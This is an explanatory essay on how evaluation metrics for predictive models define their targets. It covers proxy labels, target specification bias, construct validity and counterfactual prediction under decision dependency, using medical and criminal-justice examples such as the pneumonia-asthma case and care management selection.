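# How evaluation metrics define their targets, and whether stakeholders would agree

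## What an evaluation metric compares, and whose question it answers

A predictive model takes information about a case, such as a patient's age and past diagnoses or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an estimate of something that its users do not yet know. An evaluation metric is a number that summarises how good those estimates are. Most metrics in common use rest on the same procedure. An evaluator sets aside a collection of past cases for which an answer is already on record, runs the model on each one, and measures how far prediction and record differ. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of how researchers test such models, write the result as an average:

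$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about case $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is the answer on record, and $\ell$ is the rule for measuring the difference between the prediction and the recorded answer. In the simplest case, $\ell$ is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree, so the average is the share of wrong predictions. The formula has no separate term for what the model's users wanted to know, which can enter only through $y_i$, if the people who kept the records happened to record it.

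### From a practical goal to a score

Many health systems and insurers run care management programmes, in which nurses and other staff give extra help to patients with several chronic illnesses by checking their medicines, coordinating their appointments and phoning them regularly. Places are scarce, so somebody has to choose which patients get them. Community Care of North Carolina supports 1.6 million members of the state's public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, but can offer intensive help to fewer than 1% of them at any time (DuBard and Jackson, 2018, *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*).

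The practical goal is to give the places to the patients who will gain most from them. How much a given patient would gain is then the *target*, the quantity that people want to know, as they themselves define it. No file records that gain, so the usual approach is to assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will gain most and to predict need instead, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes. But need is a *construct*, a concept that nobody can observe directly, so developers look for something they can observe. One German insurer used software that estimated each patient's chance of at least one hospital stay in the next twelve months, as *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction* (Freund, Gondan and colleagues, 2013) reports.

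An *operationalisation* is a rule that turns a target into something people can record and score. The *label* is the recorded value, such as whether a patient went into hospital in 2010. The prediction is the software's estimate, and the score summarises how well predictions and labels agree. A *proxy label* stands in for a target of a different kind, as when a hospital stay stands in for a gain in health through nursing support. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two more examples, in which graduation stands in for academic success and hospital readmission stands in for quality of care.

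The same goal can lead to quite different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues consider three defensible ones for care management: total future cost, because saving money is part of the point; avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, because these programmes mostly prevent sudden deterioration; and the number of active chronic conditions, because managing those conditions is what the staff do. A widely used American algorithm had total cost as its label. Researchers call the work of turning a goal into a label "problem formulation", and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites ethnographic research that found it involved a good deal of judgment and negotiation. When the label does not match the decision makers' own definition of the target, the result is what Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*,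 calls target specification bias.

The word "target" causes confusion because data scientists often use "target variable" for the column of data that the model learns to predict, as Guerdan, Saxena and Chancellor (2025) do in *Measurement as Bricolage*. Here, "label" means that column, and "target" means what somebody hoped the column would stand for.

### The common metrics, from one table

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 1,000 patients, and the model flags 150 of them as likely to need a hospital stay within a year. A year later, the clinic looks up what happened to the patients.

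| | Hospital stay on record | No hospital stay on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that match the label. Here it is 60 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 87%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A model that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 90%, but would not help fill any places.

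*Sensitivity*, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of patients with a hospital stay whom the model flagged (60 of 100, or 60%). False alarms do not affect it, so flagging everybody gives 100%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without a stay whom the model did not flag (810 of 900, or 90%), and missed patients do not affect it. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who did have a stay (60 of 150, or 40%). A nurse working down the list of flagged patients would notice precision first, though it leaves out the 40 patients with a stay whom the model missed. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider precision more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity or specificity, because those two group patients by an outcome that nobody knows when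 the prediction is made.

All four need a cut-off. Most models give each patient a risk, and somebody decides how high the risk must be before a patient counts as flagged. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not need one. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a hospital stay than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. If the model in the table gave just two risk values, a high one to the 150 flagged patients and a low one to the other 850, it would order 60 × 810 = 48,600 of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs correctly and 40 × 90 = 3,600 wrongly. The other 37,800 pairs would be ties, which count half, so the AUROC would be 67,500 / 90,000 = 0.75.

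The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the table, 40% of flagged patients and 4.7% of the others went into hospital, so a model that gave the two groups risks of 40% and 4.7% would be well calibrated. If it gave them 80% and 9.4% instead, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a doctor who passed on those figures would tell patients that their risk was twice as high as it really was. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

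Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example of such a gap in ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUROC among 894 women was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

All these calculations treat the table's columns as the truth. A patient admitted to hospital for a long-planned hip replacement may well count as a true positive, while one who grew steadily worse at home and was never admitted counts as a true negative.

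### Two choices inside a metric

Choosing a metric therefore means choosing which label counts as the right answer. If the clinic replaced "had a hospital stay" with "has a doctor who thinks the programme would help", all four cells of the table could change even if the model stayed the same. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the ideal target as unobservable, and describes the common practice of picking one reasonable proxy and calculating the score as if it were the target. The score can then depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator picked. It is also unclear how high a score on a proxy should be to be good enough.

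It also means choosing how to weigh the kinds of error, and in many metrics that weighting is built in but unstated. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed patient and a false alarm the same. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading language and vision conferences and found that most of the frequently used metrics were somewhat insensitive to the type of error. Treating errors alike is an odd default for a care programme, where a false positive takes up some of a nurse's time but a false negative may lead to a preventable emergency.

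The choice of cut-off reflects this weighing. For ADNEX, doctors often use a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. In discussions that Van Calster and colleagues describe, clinicians from different countries arrived at a range of reasonable cut-offs from 5% to 40%. Although these experts agree on the label, the number of unnecessary operations they would accept per cancer varies more than tenfold, from nineteen down to one and a half.

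A metric with the wrong weights can even penalise an improvement. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, its accuracy at the 10% cut-off got markedly worse. The correction raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, and accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false positive, even though the missed cancer is the more serious mistake. One remedy is net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives at a stated exchange rate, though it doesn't fix a badly chosen label.

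### Whose definition of the target

A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in what the model predicts: the developers who build it, the experts in the field where it is used, the users who act on its output and the people those actions affect. In care management, there is evidence on each of these groups, and they differ on who should get a place in a program.

Developers tend to choose outcomes that are already in the data. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who wanted a label that was valid but also simple, cheap to obtain, usable elsewhere and possible to predict. If a label failed one of these practical criteria, they would swap it for another. Healthcare cost meets these criteria well. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, compared ten widely used risk algorithms, it judged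 them by how well they predicted cost.

The German study gives unusually direct evidence of the experts' view. Fourteen family doctors in ten practices listed the patients they would put forward for a care programme, without seeing the software's selection. Of 5,865 patients, the doctors alone picked 203, the software alone picked 281, and both picked 30. In the following year, 49% of the software's patients had a hospital stay, compared with 26% of the doctors'. Judged by the label, the software was clearly better. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* likewise found algorithms more accurate than clinical intuition at predicting unplanned care and cost, although clinicians who reviewed the algorithms' results improved them further.

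Freund and colleagues explain, partly from earlier interviews, that the doctors looked for people in fairly good health who were likely to decline and willing to take part, whereas the software picked many who were already too ill for the programme to help. Ten per cent of the patients the software chose died within the year, compared with 2% of those the doctors chose. Between 2007 and 2010, hospital stays rose by 34% a year among the doctors' patients and fell by 15% a year among the software's, though some of that fall is expected when patients are selected because of an unusually bad spell. Nobody received the programme during the follow-up year, so the study cannot show which group would have benefited more.

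Programme managers, who use these models, can hold a third view. Community Care of North Carolina switched from looking for "high risk" patients to looking for "impactable" ones, meaning those for whom care management would save the most money. DuBard and Jackson estimated the saving by comparing past participants' later spending with the spending predicted for them by a model built on untreated patients. Many very sick people scored low. In one group of patients with diabetes on dialysis, only 11% reached the threshold for priority. DuBard and Jackson put the return on investment at two to three times that of more usual selection rules. That is probably too high, since they tested the score on the same patients they had derived it from, and without randomisation. The definition also takes the payer's perspective, so it would not count a patient whose life the programme improved without saving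 money.

*Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians* (Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 24 studies of people with two or more chronic conditions and found mostly low agreement between patients and clinicians. Patients wanted above all to keep their ability to function, while clinicians concentrated on longer-term risks. None of this research asked patients to define a target for an algorithm, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that for many of them "who needs extra care?" would mean something like "who is about to stop managing at home?" A label based on hospital stays captures that only when it leads to an admission.

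### Why matching labels became the standard

Scoring by labels replaced a worse method, which was to judge a system by the impression its demonstration made. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language technology, remembered that period, and one described its performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" This was workable while everybody in the field knew everybody else. It was less satisfactory for DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent decades funding research that came with large promises. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted an approach later known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data and a score on cases not used to train the model. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, credit such benchmarks with giving researchers a way to compare results,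 share ideas and organise themselves.

The practical advantages are considerable. Labels are cheap because one set serves thousands of evaluations, and they need not be very good. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark designer does best to collect a single noisy label per item. Anyone with the same file and formula can repeat the calculation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the same institute, accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks, but points out that the ranking of image models on one dataset also largely holds on others, although their scores do not.

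The convention is still dominant. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only about half offered any evidence of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure.

There is little to object to when the label and the target are the same. ImageNet, the best-known case, is a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 classes, most of them everyday objects and animals. At least ten paid online workers looked at each picture, and the makers discarded labels on which the workers disagreed. Someone who asks whether a photograph shows a tiger wants to know, more or less, what people would agree to call it, and the label records that. The drop in the best error rate,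 from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, reflected a real improvement in image recognition.

Even here the match is imperfect. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, while the dataset allows only one. To compensate, the contest let a model make five guesses. A model could therefore give a miniature schnauzer four unrelated labels, such as "tiger" and "shovel", and still get full marks if its remaining guess was right. A model that named two other breeds of schnauzer, along with the mailbox and the street sign behind the dog, got none. Still, ten people could quickly settle what the photograph shows by looking at it, but they could not tell from a patient's insurance claims whether a nurse's phone calls would have helped her.

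## Why a model can match its labels and still miss the target

Tal calls the usual standard the label-matching conception of accuracy. On this view, a model is accurate to the extent that its predictions agree with labels collected reliably from a representative group of people. The standard is easy to apply because an evaluator can count matches without knowing any medicine. Tal objects that labels can be free of mistakes and still record something other than what the decision maker wants to know.

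### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Patients with a high predicted risk of death would be admitted, and those with a low risk would be treated at home with antibiotics. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The label was whether the patient died, and there is no reason to think the deaths were recorded incorrectly.

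Another of the project's methods produced readable rules. According to one, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was real because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that relied on the predictions would have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

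The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible weight that someone could change by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained those results as well.

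Testing on new cases from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data, so a model would have scored better by predicting low risk for asthmatics.

Tal explains that the labels recorded actual deaths, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if every patient received the same care. This is a *counterfactual* quantity, meaning that it describes what would happen under conditions that did not hold. "The same care" doesn't specify which care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what would happen if the patient went home, and Tal accepts that doctors may want several predictions, one for each option. The choice of care affects the prediction for asthmatics. If they did well partly because they sought help early, they would keep that part of their advantage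 at home, and a correct prediction for home treatment should include it. Setting the asthma weight to zero by hand removes a dangerous error but doesn't show what the right figure is.

The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. A model that screens for skin cancer usually has biopsy results as its labels, and biopsies are reliable. But doctors in the United States tend to diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so some of these patients' early cancers are missing from the data. A doctor considering a biopsy wants to know what a timely and equally careful examination would find.

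### The comparison with atomic clocks

Tal takes an alternative idea of accuracy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes an atom free from the influence of gravity, magnetic fields, heat and other atoms, which no laboratory has. More than a dozen extremely good clocks around the world each depart from this ideal in their own way, so they tick at slightly different rates.

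If a laboratory judged an ordinary clock only by how closely it matched one of these, the ordinary clock would end up with that clock's errors. Physicists therefore estimate how far each of the best clocks deviates from the definition. For example, they vary the density of caesium atoms inside the clock and calculate what its frequency would be at zero density. They account for these deviations, and the uncertainty about them, when they calibrate other clocks. Accuracy in this sense is closeness to the quantity as defined, which nobody can observe directly.

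Tal proposes that evaluators treat labels as physicists treat those clocks. The comparison supports the main point well: an excellent standard can still need a correction. It is less helpful on how to make the correction. Physicists can change the conditions inside a clock and have a theory that predicts the result very precisely, but nobody could ethically withhold intensive care from asthmatics to find out how many would die. Physicists also share a single definition of the second, while patients, doctors, administrators and insurers may, as Tal acknowledges, define the same target in conflicting ways.

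### Four kinds of error in a label

Several steps separate the target from the number in the data file, and each can introduce its own error. A *data error* is a difference between the record and the event, as when a clerk enters a positive test result as negative. *Label bias* is a difference between the actual label and the one the developers intended. If the test missed the disease, the label is wrong even if the clerk copied the result correctly.

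*Proxy bias* is the error that a proxy label introduces, as when healthcare costs stand in for illness. Tal treats it as the most obvious form of target specification bias, and developers can often reduce it by choosing a better label. The asthma case is harder because the label and the target are both deaths from pneumonia and differ only in the care patients receive. No hospital has records of the deaths that would have occurred under equal care, so there is no better label to choose. Someone has to infer the target from what did happen, using medical knowledge about why it happened.

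Other writers make these distinctions differently. For instance, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) counts a badly chosen proxy as label bias.

To see how such errors affect a score, suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a condition, 100 in each of two groups of 500. Doctors have diagnosed most of the cases in group A but only half of those in group B, and have diagnosed no healthy people.

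| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| People with the condition | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| People with the condition on record | 90 | 50 | 140 |

A model that copies the labels has an accuracy of 100%, but it finds 140 of the 200 true cases (70%) and only 50% of those in group B. A second model that finds every true case with no false alarms has an accuracy of 94%, because it differs from the labels on the 60 people whom the doctors missed. If an evaluator could see who really had the condition, the first model would score 94% and the second 100%.

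Using a different metric does not help. The AUROC against the labels is 1 for the first model and about 0.97 for the second. Checking the groups separately may make things worse. Measured against the labels, the second model's precision is 90% in group A and 50% in group B, so a careful evaluator might conclude that it raises too many false alarms in group B and adjust it to flag fewer people there.

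The harm comes from the pattern in the missing diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues explain that when labels are wrong completely at random, a model can still learn the correct boundary between sick and healthy people, and it may perform better than its measured score. Systematic errors shift the boundary the model learns. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, nobody can detect the problem from the score.

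The 60 missing cases are label bias if the developers meant to record who has the condition, because the label is then wrong in those cases. If they meant to record who received a diagnosis, the label is correct in every case, but a doctor trying to find sick people needs a different one, so the problem is target specification bias.

### Construct validity

The example gives the true number of cases, which real evaluators rarely know. Social scientists have long faced the same difficulty with constructs such as intelligence and social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to algorithms. It starts from the premise that every label involves a *measurement model*, a set of assumptions that connects the construct to something observable. Someone who uses income to measure social status has assumed that the two are the same, even if they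 never wrote that down.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. For example, if a ruler's errors are random, the average of many measurements will approach a person's true height. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a stable figure that was too high, especially for men.

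"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects. Several of its examples come from software that scores American teachers by changes in their students' test results.

| Aspect | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | An experienced teacher's score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | Test results cover only part of what makes a teacher effective |
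| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | A measure of social status should predict something about what people buy |
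| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers believe about the construct? | People of lower social status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

The usual test on held-out cases does not assess any of the seven types of validity. Even predictive validity concerns how well a measure predicts facts that the developers left out of it, so a model's success in reproducing the label it was trained on is not evidence of predictive validity.

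COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, shows how a measure can pass some checks and fail others. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The scores probably look plausible, since they draw on several theories of crime, and they would probably agree with the scores of other tools. But if those tools also use arrests, the agreement gives false reassurance, because all of them count false arrests as reoffending and miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

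Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that an evaluator has to argue for, so their framework sets no passing threshold. Most of their examples are failures that someone had already found. They argue convincingly that the checks could have revealed these problems earlier, but they don't show that developers who use the checks catch such problems in time. Researchers have since applied the framework to newer areas. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, uses the same seven aspects of validity to examine language models that judge other systems' output.

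### Five sources of target variable bias

Construct validity gives an evaluator questions to ask about a label. Tracing how the data came about helps explain how the label went wrong. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this with diagrams that show which events influence which. They write $Y^*$ for the unobserved target and $Y$ for the label, and name five sources of what they call target variable bias.

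The first is *outcome measurement error*, where the label systematically mismeasures the target, as when courts use re-arrest to measure reoffending. This can happen in any prediction task, even one where the prediction has no influence on the outcome, such as rating how toxic online comments are.

The other four arise only when an earlier decision affected the outcome. This *decision dependency* is common because organisations mostly want predictions about things they hope to change.

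*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions made the recorded outcome better or worse, as intensive care did for asthmatics. With *selective labels*, the outcome is recorded only for people who received a certain decision. A court can learn whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail only if a judge grants bail. *Selection bias* occurs when the decision depended on people's characteristics, leaving some groups scarce in the data. Models that predict re-arrest have worked less well for groups to whom judges had often denied bail. *Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A social worker screening reports of child neglect may have heard details over the phone that were never recorded in the database, and those details may have affected both the decision to investigate and what later happened to the child.

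These problems often occur together. If judges release only the defendants they trust, and base that trust partly on how defendants behave in court, then the same dataset has selective labels, selection bias and confounding.

The right target depends on the decision. A child welfare agency deciding whether to offer help wants to know the risk to the child without it, and a bank deciding whether to grant a loan wants to know the risk of default if it does. In both cases, the records lack the relevant outcome for many people.

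Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which other researchers devised for child welfare. People imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, then consider what would still worry them about using it. The pneumonia model fails this test because even a perfect forecast of who would die under the usual care would give asthmatics a low risk. The test costs nothing and needs no data, but it can only reveal problems that someone taking part can think of.

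### The mathematics of decision dependency

The difference between the two quantities is easy to state in symbols, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, which tests whether language models respect it when they write prediction code, sets it out concisely. Let $X$ be the recorded characteristics of a person. Let $T$ be 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the recorded outcome. Write $Y(0)$ for the outcome that the person would have without the intervention and $Y(1)$ for the outcome with it. Only one of these two ever happens. A model that learns from all the records estimates

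$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X],$$

which is the average recorded outcome among people with characteristics $X$ under whatever decisions they happened to receive. Someone who must decide whether to intervene often wants

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X],$$

which is the average outcome if none of these people received the intervention.

Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Doctors send 900 of them to intensive care, where 45 die, and treat the other 100 at home, where 30 die. A model trained on these records would learn the overall death rate, 7.5%, but the death rate among patients treated at home is 30%. If those 100 patients are typical of all 1,000, then 30% is the risk a doctor needs to know before sending a patient with asthma home.

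That "if" stands for several assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of a person who went without the intervention is that person's $Y(0)$. It goes with an assumption of no interference, which means that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *Conditional ignorability* means that among people with the same $X$, those who received the intervention and those who did not had the same prospects without it. *Overlap* means that for every $X$ that matters, some people did go without it, so the probability $p_0(X) = \Pr(T=0 \mid X)$ is above zero. Under these assumptions,

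$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X, T=0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X].$$

The first step follows from consistency and the second from ignorability. In practice, the formula tells an analyst to train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. An alternative is to keep everyone in the calculation but give each person a weight, $w = \mathbf{1}\{T=0\}/p_0(X)$, which is zero for anyone who received the intervention:

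$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[wY \mid X].$$

In the example, one asthmatic in ten stayed at home, so each one who stayed at home has a weight of 10. The 30 deaths then count as 300 in 1,000, which again gives 30%.

The assumptions often fail. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure, it gives an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If she enters "no" for the medicine, the predicted risk drops to 8%. The medicine is very unlikely to cause the difference. More probably, people who took it had a history of high blood pressure that the model did not include, so ignorability fails. The simple remedy of training only on people without the medicine would not correct the error, because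 the model would still give about 8%.

Overlap fails completely when every patient in the data received the same treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used only patients who had received this treatment, yet 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data contain no information about what happens without the machine.

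Consistency fails when a model's users misunderstand what "untreated" means. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British family doctors use it when they discuss statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for whether people started taking statins during those ten years. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

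Randomised trials avoid confounding because treatment is assigned by chance. Van Geloven and colleagues consider them the only source of data from which purely predictive methods can estimate these risks. But trials tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients doctors see. An analyst using ordinary records has to measure whatever influenced both treatment and outcome, and choose carefully what to include in the model. In a model of covid-19 deaths based on over 17 million British patient records, current smokers appeared to have a lower risk. A likely reason is that the model also included lung disease, which is one of the ways smoking causes harm. Because of this finding, French policy-makers almost left smokers out of their measures to protect vulnerable people.

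### When an extra predictor makes a model worse

Many developers give a model all the data they have, expecting useful information to improve the predictions and useless information to do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this approach can fail when the label differs systematically from the target.

The main example uses arrests as the label and criminal behaviour as the target. Suppose two people have three past arrests each. One lives in a neighbourhood where police make an arrest for every second offence, and the other lives where they make one for every tenth. The first person has probably committed about six offences and the second about thirty. If behaviour tends to continue, the second is more likely to offend again. But the first may well be more likely to be *arrested* again, because police there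 make arrests for a larger share of offences. Giving a model the neighbourhood as an input will therefore make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

The general result compares two models, both of which learn to predict the label $Y$. The simple one uses the predictors $X$ and gives $\hat{Y}_X = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. The complex one also uses $Z$, here the neighbourhood, and gives $\hat{Y}_{X,Z} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z]$. With $Y^*$ for the target, their theorem is equivalent to

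$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} - Y^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Y}_X - Y^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} \mid X)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}, Y^* \mid X)\big].$$

The left side is the change in squared error on the target when the model gains $Z$, so a positive number means the predictions got worse. The variance on the right measures how much $Z$ moves the predictions, and it can't be negative. The covariance measures whether $Z$ moves them towards the target.

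If the label and the target are the same, the average covariance equals the average variance. The right side is then zero or negative, so extra information can only help, as the usual advice assumes. If $Z$ moves the predictions in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and the complex model is certain to be worse. It is also worse if $Z$ moves them in the right direction but much too far, which makes the covariance positive but less than half the variance. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information still helps in general when the label's errors are purely random, meaning that the label equals the target plus independent noise.

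They tried this on the records of 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in a large American county. Nobody knows which of these people actually committed another crime, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simple model, which used age and past arrests, did better when they assumed people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, while the complex model did better when they assumed these people offended more by a large enough margin. The arrest data alone cannot show which assumption is right, so choosing the predictors requires a view about how the police work.

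The second test used health data that included a more direct measure of need. Both models learned to predict healthcare costs, one from 150 predictors and the other from 128 that excluded past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer predictors found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. This is stronger evidence than the test with simulated crimes, although the public dataset is a synthetic version of real records, and a count of chronic diseases is only a stand-in for need.

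### Whether prediction was ever meant to be counterfactual

Someone might object that machine learning was never designed to predict counterfactuals. A model learns associations from records of what happened, and it is accurate if those associations also hold for new patients from the same population. On this view, it is unfair to criticize the pneumonia model for correctly predicting asthmatics' death rate.

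Tal replies that this confuses intended labels with target variables. Intended labels are what a perfectly collected dataset would contain, such as a correct record of every death. They are still only evidence about the target, and how good that evidence is depends on what the decision maker wants to know.

The reply is convincing when people use the prediction to choose a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a model that ignores treatment rests on the implicit assumption that doctors will keep making the same decisions. A doctor who uses it to make different decisions contradicts that assumption. *From algorithms to action* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about cancer care, where a model can be accurate under the old treatment policy and still harm patients once doctors use it to set a new one.

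But the claim doesn't hold for all predictions. A manager who wants to know how many intensive care beds the hospital will need next winter should assume that doctors will treat asthmatics as they always have. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept ordinary predictions for planning care and for offering patients psychological support, and Tal thinks label-matching may be good enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations. The same model, with the same labels, can therefore be accurate for the manager planning beds but dangerously wrong for a doctor in the emergency department.

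A developer could try to satisfy both by labeling the output "risk under current care" and leaving doctors to adjust for the effects of that care. But doctors would then have to know what care each type of patient currently receives, and this is often poorly defined. In the pneumonia project, researchers needed a readable rule and conversations with physicians to work out what had happened to the asthmatics.

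The counterfactual standard has drawbacks too, because its scores depend on assumptions, such as ignorability, that developers cannot confirm from the data. Tal wants developers to report an uncertainty margin with these scores, but says the methods for doing so in machine learning are still at an early stage.

Somebody also has to decide which conditions to hold equal. It makes little sense, for example, to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Tal also claims that correcting the target can improve accuracy and fairness together, although many researchers expect a trade-off between them. The patients with asthma would indeed get both a more accurate estimate and the care they need. However, the two improve together because the choice of conditions builds a view of fair treatment into the definition of the target, so people who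 disagree about what is fair will also disagree about what is accurate.

### How large the gap is

The symbols also give an exact expression for the error that decision dependency causes:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \Pr(T=1 \mid X) \times \big(\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X, T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X, T=1]\big).$$

The gap is the share of people who received the intervention, multiplied by its average effect on them. In the invented asthma figures, with typical patients at home, it is 90% × (5% − 30%), or −22.5 percentage points. If few people receive an intervention, or if it does little for them, the label is almost as good as the target. A developer can't tell from the theory whether either is true, because the average effect depends on what would have happened to the treated people without the intervention, which can't be observed.

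It also cannot show how often developers choose a label that does not fit their purpose. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined ten recent papers that presented tools for clinical decisions based on the text of health records. When the predicted variable did not match the clinical goal, the developers had chosen it based on which datasets they could get. Ten papers from one area of medicine can show how this mismatch happens, but not how common it is.

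In England, about 30% of people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis, and other slowly developing diseases also go unnoticed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies chronic kidney disease, which doctors look for much more often in people with diabetes. The odds that a patient had a particular urine test within six months were about ten times higher with diabetes than without. The paper defines its target as a patient's risk of being diagnosed if doctors tested everyone as often as they test people with diabetes.

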